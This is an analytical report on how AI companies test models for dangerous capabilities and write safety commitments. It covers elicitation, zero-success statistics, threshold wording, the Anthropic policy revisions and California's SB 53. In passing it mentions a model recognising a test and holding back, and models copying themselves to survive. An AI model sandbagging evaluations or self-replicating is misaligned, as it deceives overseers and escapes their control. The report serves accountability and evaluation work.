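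There doesn't seem to be a second version of STREAM yet. Reed and colleagues were still using the first in October 2025, and most of the later work comes from other groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes tests meant to make different companies' results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks comparable. The tests use standard descriptions of the attacker and the attacker's resources, whereas STREAM lets each company choose its own.

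For other risks, the guidance is more scattered. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, says that tests of AI agents raise further questions, such as how reliable the agent is and how testers set up its isolated environment, but refers readers elsewhere for the answers. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a common format for reporting the risks from models that companies use internally. The Canadian government's advice, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is more general. It says evaluators should explain what a test is for and document its methods.

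*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short template for reporting any kind of test. It is much less detailed than STREAM on dangerous capabilities, but it adds a procedure for disputing results, which STREAM lacks. The developer would name a team to answer challenges, publish deadlines for its replies, and correct the report or run more tests if a critic was right. A similar rule could have helped at the medical journals that rejected so many correction letters.

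### How elicitation changes a score

The same model can get very different scores on the same test. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, gives several examples in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), written when the leading models were much weaker than today's. The largest jump he describes in a company's own reporting is for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He says the company first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

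The test, RE-Bench, consists of seven machine-learning tasks that each take a human several hours, such as making a slow program run faster. Google left out two that needed internet access. The score for each task is

$$\frac{y - y_s}{y_r - y_s},$$

where $y$ is the model's result, $y_s$ is the result of the poor solution it starts with, and $y_r$ is the result of a good solution by the task's author. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the model matched the author.

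Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the new average as 0.73 and explains that the company recalculated it using the methodology of METR, which created the test. This method fixes the total time and takes the best run within it, which in one of Google's settings meant the best of 43 runs of 45 minutes each. The model was the same. The lower number is roughly what it achieves on a typical try, and the higher number is what someone could get by running it dozens of times and keeping the best result. However, the card's text still put the model at "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance", so a reader who skipped the table would have missed the change.

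Extra attempts have a large effect on pass-or-fail tests too. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in ten tries is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model solved it once in ten tries. It reasoned that someone could probably improve such a model until it succeeded much more often. Later it gave its models only one attempt at some tasks. Stein-Perlman preferred the original plan in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), but mentioned that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed.

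The right number of attempts to count in a test depends on whether the user can recognise a good one. A programmer can usually run ten versions of a program and keep the fastest. Someone trying to grow a virus may not know which of ten suggestions is right, and could need weeks to try each one. Counting the best of ten is a fair measure of how useful a model is for programming, but in biology it is closer to an upper limit. A company can avoid the argument by reporting both the single-attempt and best-of-ten scores.

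A score can depend on how the test is run as well as on the number of attempts. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor, while METR had measured 0.51 for the older version. Anthropic attributed the gap to differences in infrastructure and cautioned that the scores weren't directly comparable. If better elicitation explains most of the gap, it raised the score about ten times as much as the new model did.

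Meta tested its models on cybersecurity tasks without letting them reason step by step or use tools, and concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt the field. When other researchers allowed both, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman also thought that Meta's models weren't dangerous, but Meta's test hadn't shown that.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked and says that companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that an outsider can't assume a score understates a model's ability by only a little, but they can't show how large the typical error is.

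### Which result would have changed the conclusion

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that companies didn't specify which results would have changed their conclusions. Reed and colleagues made the same complaint later that year. For example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. On three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, o3 matched or beat human experts, and the company described the fourth as nearly too easy to be useful. It didn't explain why these results put o3 just below the threshold rather than above it.

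He found the same problem in cybersecurity. OpenAI argued that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles, but it never defined "sufficiently", and one of its systems had solved 70% of them. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better on three simulated networks than an earlier model, which had already beaten two of the three.

Google came closer to explaining its reasoning. Its multiple-choice biology questions tested knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack, so a model that couldn't answer them was less likely to be dangerous. This is a good argument if the score is low, but Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored its predecessors on all of those benchmarks, and Google didn't say how high a score would make the argument fail. Google also set internal alert thresholds well below the level of real danger, but the model card didn't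 disclose them.

Google's RE-Bench results show a problem that private thresholds can cause. In May, Google argued in its model card that Gemini was "still far from matching human performance". By June, it was reporting that the model's best runs reached between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions. It still concluded that the model was below the alert threshold, this time because it had set the threshold above human performance. Google reasoned that the tasks should be especially easy for AI because they are short and self-contained. That is plausible, and the threshold may well have been in place all along, but outsiders couldn't tell because they had seen Google give a new reason for the same conclusion.

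McCaslin and colleagues propose that companies decide in advance what a score would show. A *rule-out* result gives high confidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a *rule-in* result gives high confidence that it has one. One test usually can't provide both. If a model fails an easy test, it will almost certainly fail at the real task, but passing shows little. With a very hard, realistic test, passing is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but failing shows little. In one of their examples, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence against the ability, while a higher score is only weak evidence for it and leads to more testing.

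Rule-out tests stop working as models improve, and companies don't always keep track of this. In its report on one model, Anthropic said it no longer considered a set of biology questions valid for ruling out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic then reported results on the same questions for its next generation of models without repeating the caveat.

None of the companies identifiably replied in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post. One commenter defended their high thresholds by arguing that the tests didn't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model could score very well and still be of little use in practice. This may well have been a good reason for high thresholds in 2025, but a company can publish a high threshold as easily as a low one. OpenAI gave numerical thresholds for GPT-5.5 a year later, which suggests that the demand for published thresholds was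 reasonable, though it doesn't show that the criticism prompted OpenAI to provide them.

Stein-Perlman doubted that the results greatly influenced what companies did. If he is right, publishing thresholds in advance is even more valuable, because readers could see when a company crossed one and carried on anyway.

### What zero successes can show

A company may report that its model never succeeded at a dangerous task. The calculation for a drug with no serious reactions works here too. If the $n$ attempts are independent, solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for the success rate $p$ gives its 95% upper bound:

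$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the true rate were higher than this bound, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. For large $n$, the bound is close to $3/n$.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 new tries, if the rate is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | over 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
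| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The last column matters because attackers can try again. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no successes in 50 trials on eight of its 11 tests of situational awareness, such as whether a model can understand and change its own setup. For any one of those tests, the result is consistent with a true success rate of 5%, and a model with that rate would more likely than not succeed within 14 tries. The failures are still good evidence that the model couldn't do these things reliably.

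Combining the eight tests into 400 failures lowers the bound to about 0.7%, but only for the average success rate across the tests. The model could have had a success rate of 5% on one of them and zero on the others.

The formula also depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a company gives its model 30 tries at each of ten laboratory problems and it fails all 300. The average success rate on those ten problems is probably below 1%. But a reader probably wants to know about laboratory problems in general, and for that purpose the company has tested only ten. Even if it picked them at random from all such problems, up to

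$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%$$

of the others could be ones that the model can solve. If it picked them because they were convenient to grade, the formula gives no bound at all.

Attempts can also all fail for the same reason. If the testing software rejects every answer because of a formatting error, the model will fail 300 times out of 300, and the formula will still give a bound of 1%. More attempts would make the bound tighter but not more accurate. The same is true if every attempt uses a weak prompt or lacks a tool that an attacker would have, or if the model recognises the test and holds back. Meta could have repeated its original cybersecurity tests thousands of times without learning what the models could do with tools.

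The bound therefore applies to one version of a model, on the tasks the company tried, with the prompts, tools and time it allowed. "The model succeeded in none of 300 attempts under these conditions" is a checkable claim, but the company needs a separate argument to support the much broader claim that "the model cannot do this." That argument is strongest when the tasks were much easier than a real attack and the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed.

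### One result, written two ways

Suppose an invented company has tested whether its new model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. It might write:

> Our model's knowledge of laboratory biology has improved, but it is still well short of what would meaningfully help a novice cause serious harm.

A complete account of the same result could read:

> We are concerned about people with no more than an undergraduate science degree who try to grow a known dangerous virus and need help when their experiments fail. From 12 to 16 May, we tested the released version of the model, 3.4, on 120 unpublished questions. Each describes a failed experiment with a harmless virus and asks for the cause. Two outside virologists wrote the questions and a third checked the answers. Two other virologists graded the model's responses without knowing where they came from, and agreed on 93%. The model had web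 search, ten attempts at each question and no filters, and we spent 80 hours improving the prompts. It got 31% of individual attempts right, and at least one of the ten attempts right on 54 questions, or 45% (95% interval: 36% to 54%). In April, 20 science graduates with web search but no AI averaged 22% on the same questions, and 12 virologists averaged 58%, with one attempt per question. On 2 May, before testing began, we registered two cutoffs with an outside institute, which also holds the questions and all 1,200 responses. If the model had answered 17 or fewer questions correctly in ten attempts, we would have ruled the capability out. If it had answered 81 or more, we would have ruled it in and treated the model as dangerous. The model answered 54, which is between the cutoffs, so we can't rule the capability in or out.

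The cutoffs allow for chance. With 17 correct answers, the whole 95% interval would fall below the graduates' average, and with 81 it would lie above the virologists'. Both comparisons favour the model because it gets ten attempts to a person's one. This makes the low cutoff hard to meet, so a model that meets it is probably weak. The high cutoff is more of a policy choice. Answering questions about harmless viruses doesn't prove that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work, but the company has decided not to wait for proof.

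The institute could show the account is false by counting the responses again, or by finding that the company changed the cutoffs after 2 May. Other virologists could argue that the questions are too easy or that 80 hours wasn't enough. Because the company had to state its cutoffs, readers can also see that its shorter version was wrong. The test didn't show that the model was "well short" of anything.

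## How can thresholds, safeguards and promises be written so that a breach shows?

Companies promise in their safety frameworks what they will do if a test goes badly, but many of these promises are worded so loosely that a company could hardly break them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all leave important parts of their frameworks to their own judgement, and all three have allowed for exceptions. Even precise wording doesn't help much if the company can change it just before it applies, so readers also need the old versions and the reason for each change.

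### The five parts of a commitment

A testable commitment has this form: if a named test gives a stated result, a named safeguard will be in place before a named act, and a named person decides whether the company has met the conditions. Take the invented company whose model answered 54 of 120 virology questions, between its two cutoffs. It could have promised in advance:

> If the model answers more than 17 of the 120 questions in ten attempts, or if we have not finished the test, we will not give customers access until our biology filter has passed its own published test. Our chief safety officer decides whether the filter has passed, and publishes a signed decision before the release.

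To break this promise, the company would have to release the model without a signed decision, or sign one that the test records contradict. Either would be fairly easy to prove. If any part of the promise is missing, nothing the company does would break it.

| Missing part | What the promise might look like | How the company can always keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | "If the model could seriously help someone make a weapon..." | Choose a test afterwards on which the model does badly |
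| Result | "If the virology test raises serious concerns..." | Never find the score concerning |
| Safeguard | "...we will apply appropriate protections." | Call the existing protections appropriate |
| Act | "...we will introduce the filter." | Release the model now and add the filter later |
| Person | "...once we are satisfied that the filter works." | Find somebody in the company who is satisfied |

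Real frameworks contain similar wording. According to METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, Amazon promises that its development team will apply "appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses one of the company's thresholds. xAI has numerical thresholds, which is unusual, but says it "may utilize" them, so they don't commit it to much.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe the same if-then structure in risk management terms in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. When a measure of danger, such as a test score, reaches a set level, a measure of how well the protections work must reach a set level too. They also want the company to explain why that much protection is enough, to leave a safety margin, and to pause if it can't meet the requirement. Without the explanation, a company could make a checkable commitment to a safeguard that is useless.

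The company also has to decide what happens when a test is inconclusive. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that a model had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A promise that applies only once a model *has* a dangerous ability may never take effect if the evidence stays ambiguous. The invented promise avoids this by requiring the filter unless the test rules the ability out.

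OpenAI's case also shows why a company should choose the safeguard early. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the changes, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities when it revised the framework in April 2025.

### Two thresholds in three frameworks

The table paraphrases one biological threshold and one AI-research threshold from each company. Google DeepMind's are from version 3.0, published in September 2025. Version 3.1, issued in April 2026, added warning levels that prompt an assessment before a model reaches the main thresholds.

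| Framework | Biological threshold | AI-research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
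| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

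None of the biological thresholds names a test or a score. OpenAI's has the most stable baseline, because the tools available in 2021 don't change. Researchers could run an uplift study on a difficult laboratory task, giving one group of novices the model and limiting another to those tools. But if 20% succeeded with the model and 12% without it, OpenAI would still have to decide whether eight percentage points was "meaningful". Anthropic would have to make the same judgment about "significantly". Google's threshold depends on expected harm, so someone also has to estimate how likely an attack is.

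European rules require more. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. But a reader couldn't use the published thresholds to measure whether a model has reached a tier, though the companies may give regulators more detail than they publish.

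The companies also leave themselves discretion over what happens after a model crosses the biological threshold. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it doesn't define what counts as sufficient. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters at least as robust as its first ones. That promise is more specific, and someone with access to the old and new filters could test it by running the same attacks on both. However, Anthropic adds that the details may change and that it can't guarantee it will always meet its own recommended standard.

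Anthropic's AI-research threshold contains the most numbers. It defines a doubling of progress as two years' worth in one. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to

$$9 \times 9 = 81,$$

so a doubled year needs an 81-fold gain. Anthropic compares the new pace with the pace it would expect without AI's help and with the fastest it has observed without that help, over at least three generations of models. The rest is judgement. It must be "plausible" that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and a continued trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

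In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain and a factor of 2 an 81-fold gain, and probably no one can measure AI progress that precisely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,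 so the public can't settle the question.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. This is sensible because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But as Zinner notes, Anthropic didn't specify which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when, so it would be hard to show later that the forecast was wrong.

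It is also unclear which duties the announcement triggered. Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. Yet the day before the filing, Anthropic said in a system card that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic may therefore have met the threshold without having a model that counts as crossing it.

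All three companies have also made exceptions that depend on what competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 revision allowed it to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment, so outsiders would at least know it had used the exception. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic went further in 2026 by rebuilding its policy around the problem of what competitors do.

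### What Anthropic changed in version 3

In its earlier policies, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. According to PC Gamer, the original version required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed that general commitment. It separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

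Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second situation, Anthropic would delay until its own protections were at least as good as its competitors'.

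Neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies. A critic who accused it of breaking these promises would need to know what Anthropic knew about its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. It argued that if a careful developer stops and others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet. Firstpost reports that the company also cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

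Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth much. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that it was responsible for that impression. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a general right to revise a policy as one learns is very different from making the policy conditional on competitors.

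The commenter has the stronger argument. A warning elsewhere in the document that the company may change its mind doesn't tell readers how firm a particular promise is. If Anthropic had included the condition in the original commitment, by writing "we will pause unless our competitors carry on", there would have been much less to argue about. Its collective-action argument may still be correct, but it supports a conditional promise, which the company could have made in 2023.

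Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that its new policy doesn't prevent a pause. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause that a company chooses may protect the public as well as one it promised, but to hold Anthropic to this one, outsiders would need a definition of "advanced" and a condition for ending the pause.

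### Why old versions belong in the disclosure

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect. The company could therefore weaken a rule on the day it would otherwise have broken the old one and still keep this commitment.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it called ASL-3. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. On 8 July 2026, Anthropic changed its AI-research threshold, a week before the date by which METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed it. Under the revised wording, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress was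 steady or slowing, even if progress was much faster than it would have been without AI.

Anthropic logged both changes and gave reasons. It argued that excluding sophisticated insiders made little difference to the biological risk, because few employees could steal a model and most of the risk came from large numbers of users getting around the filters. It said the research threshold was meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, which steady progress wouldn't show. Neither reason is obviously wrong, and the timing doesn't prove bad faith, but outsiders need the dates and the old wording to ask whether the company changed a threshold because it was about to cross it.

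Anthropic's records are good by the industry's standards. It keeps old versions of its policy online and publishes marked-up copies of most of its smaller revisions. Its policy page had no marked-up copy of version 3.0, the largest change. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossings-out, so a table would work better, listing each old commitment and whether the company had kept it, weakened it, made it conditional or dropped it.

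Outsiders can learn a lot from small changes in wording. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph in Anthropic's prospectus and noticed that the version filed on 10 November no longer contained a sentence saying the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the research threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

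A company could make such changes much easier to judge by giving, say, 60 days' notice before weaker rules take effect, and by reporting, whenever it changes a threshold, whether any current model would have crossed the old one.

### Safeguards and the attackers they are meant to stop

"Robust protections" is as hard to test as "significant help". A stronger claim gives the attack success rate, the effort that went into the test, how much of the company's traffic the safeguard covers, and how quickly the company fixes failures. The invented company might write:

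> From 1 to 26 June, 40 outside testers spent 2,000 hours trying to get version 3.4 to give detailed help with ten biological tasks. We offered to pay them for each success, but they had none. In a separate automated test, 30 of 5,000 attacks succeeded (0.6%). The filter covers all traffic except that of 14 approved researchers. In the past six months we found four attacks that worked on the public product. The median time from first known use to a fix was 31 hours.

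The hours matter because a failure to break the filter means little if nobody tried very hard. If every hour of testing has the same small chance of success, 2,000 hours without one give a 95% upper bound of about $3/2{,}000$, or 0.15% an hour. Now suppose that 1,000 equally skilled attackers spend ten hours each. They could have up to

$$10{,}000 \times 0.0015 = 15$$

successes, and the company's result would still be unsurprising. After only 20 hours of testing, the same calculation would allow 1,500.

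Coverage can matter more than the success rate. If the filter lets through 0.6% of attacks but 2% of traffic bypasses it, and attacks are spread evenly, the share that gets through is

$$0.98 \times 0.006 + 0.02 \approx 2.6\%,$$

more than four times as much. An attacker who only used the uncovered route wouldn't face the filter at all. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in filtering contractors' conversations was a failure of coverage.

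A company should measure its response time to an attack from the first use that appears in its logs. If it measures from when staff notice the attack, it could report a fix within a day even if the attack had worked for months.

Anthropic's claim about its in-house search for jailbreaks is only partly checkable. The company judged the search's success itself, but it did say what it compared the search with, namely the reward schemes it had run against its biological-weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September 2026.

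Claims about protecting a model's weights also need to name the attacker. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five security levels by the kind of attacker they should withstand. Level 2 is meant for professional but opportunistic attackers, and level 4 for the ordinary operations of the most capable state hackers. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind now commits to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it covered. Both companies could truthfully describe their security as "strong" while referring to different sets of attackers.

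In a checkable security claim, the company states the attacker's skill, budget, time and inside help, and lists the attackers the claim excludes. It also gives the date of the last serious attempt to break in, who made it, how long they had, and what counted as success. The company can publish most of this without describing its defences. "We know of no theft" is a weaker claim, because a skilled thief might leave no trace.

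Security promises also have to name a result. For models that cross the AI-research threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry aim for roughly RAND's level 4 and limit what even a chief executive could do with a model. Anthropic itself plans to complete "moonshot R&D for security" projects, which explore unusual ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers. This research may be very valuable, but the company could finish every project and still have weights that a state could steal.

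### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
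|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance had the widest gap, probably because other industries have worked out how to assign responsibility. The median company scored zero on whether it had an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. It is hard to show who broke a promise when no decision-maker is named.

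Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be more useful to companies working out their own practices than to outsiders holding those companies to account. That is a problem now that California can fine companies for breaking their frameworks.

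The scores measure whether a company wrote a commitment down, not whether the commitment is any good or the company keeps it. A careful company with a short document would score badly. The scoring also involves judgement, and Siméon Campos, a co-author, led the proposal that supplied the team's standard. However, the team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can identify the exact score it disputes. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since replaced. Version 3 gave outside reviewers a larger role but weakened the commitment to pause, so it could score higher or lower.

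### The case for discretion

Companies have good reasons not to fix every threshold years in advance. In its first policy, Anthropic planned stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. By October 2024, it had decided that the level of this ability it had originally specified didn't justify those safeguards. A company that had to follow the old rule would have spent time and money guarding against the wrong danger.

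The same policy required tests to show a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing power, but nobody could predict abilities accurately enough to show this. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed often. A fixed test can make a company less safe if staff treat a pass as permission to ignore other evidence.

A company's promises can all cover the wrong act. Frameworks mostly restrict releasing dangerous models, but a company can use a model to speed up its own research without releasing it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that release policies may need an addition covering the pace of development, and it plans to publish a framework for this by 15 January 2027.

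These reasons justify changing a threshold, but not making it vague. Anthropic could see that its rule on self-copying was wrong partly because the rule was specific. It would have been harder to find a mistake in a promise to "take appropriate action on autonomous capabilities".

A company can keep a precise rule and still depart from it, provided it records each departure and the reason. Anthropic did this in 2024, when it listed four ways it had fallen short in the first year of its policy. Besides the late evaluation and the weak elicitation, it had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with ones it considered better, and had not designed the tests in one area to show the sixfold margin. It gave reasons for all of these except the weak elicitation, judged that all four posed minimal risk, and rewrote the policy in response to three of them. The list makes it possible for a sceptic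 to argue that the company was changing its rules to fit its behaviour.

Under the current policy, Anthropic has to discuss "noteworthy" departures in its risk reports, so it decides which ones readers learn about, possibly months later. A stricter record would list every departure within days. An entry might read:

> On 9 June we gave 14 vaccine researchers access to version 3.4 before the filter had passed its test, contrary to section 2.1. The chief safety officer approved this on 8 June because the filter was blocking 30% of their legitimate questions. We will check their logs on 9 July. If we find any request for help with a weapon, we will treat the decision as a mistake and end the access.

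An outsider could disagree with the decision and still check in July whether the company had kept its promise. Fifty similar entries in the record would mean that either the rule was badly designed or the company was ignoring it. An empty record is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the company followed its rules or that nobody wrote the departures down. Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously and updates its board on those reports every quarter, but it says only that it "may" tell the public about a serious breach it has confirmed.

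## What happens if an AI company's risk statement is false?

California can seek up to $1 million from a large AI company that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made it honestly and reasonably. The European Commission can impose much larger fines, but its rules mostly concern what companies tell regulators. The public accusations so far, most of them against OpenAI, suggest that specific wording makes a dispute much easier to settle. Specific wording also makes a company easier to accuse, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely.

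### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

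A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks from models it uses internally. The company decides what to promise on each. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, says in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). For example, a company must describe how it defines its thresholds, but the thresholds don't have to include numbers.

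When a company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Until it does, readers could be comparing the company's conduct with rules it has already dropped.

A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a model. Besides basic facts about the model, the report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else the company did to follow its framework. The legislature declared in the same law that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary but didn't list what a summary must contain, so a company can leave out the number of attempts or what score would have worried it.

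Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these documents through a records request. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents.

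SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. They don't have to send that version to anyone, so an official who doubts a redaction would presumably have to demand the document in an investigation.

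### Three sentences under the ban

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban doesn't cover a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a company can still violate it with an unreasonable claim that it sincerely believed.

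Courts have had little chance to interpret this ban, but the securities cases on misleading statements give some idea of how they might. Suppose the invented company with the biology filter publishes these three sentences about version 3.4 of its model:

> Our biology filter screened every customer request in June.

> We have robust safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

> We believe the catastrophic risk from this model is low.

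The attorney general could check the sentence about June against the company's logs. If 2% of requests had bypassed the filter, the sentence would be false, and probably materially so, since an attacker could have used the unfiltered route. The company might still avoid a penalty if its monitoring had wrongly shown full coverage and it had taken reasonable care to check the monitoring. If an engineer had reported the gap to managers before publication, that defence would probably fail.

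The sentence about "robust" safeguards would probably count as puffery, but it could still mislead readers in an extreme case. If the company knew its filter had been off all month, a court might well decide that readers would have assumed it was on.

The sentence about low risk would be false if the people who approved it privately thought the risk was high, but emails rarely prove that clearly. As in *Omnicare*, investigators would probably learn more from what the company left out about how it formed the opinion. That evidence also matters to the exception for reasonable statements, because a court must ask how the company reached a belief to judge whether it was reasonable.

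Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under these rules. Penalties depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. According to the California Assembly's analysis, lawmakers amended the bill to lower the proposed maximum from $10 million and add the good-faith exception.

The attorney general also needs a way to learn that a statement is false. SB 53 forbids companies from retaliating against employees who report a violation, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the gap in the filter might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

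The good-faith exception covers only statements. Breaking a framework is a separate violation, and the text contains no exception for a company that did so by honest mistake. A company that misread its own promise might therefore avoid a penalty for claiming to have kept it but still face one for breaking it.

### New York and the European Union

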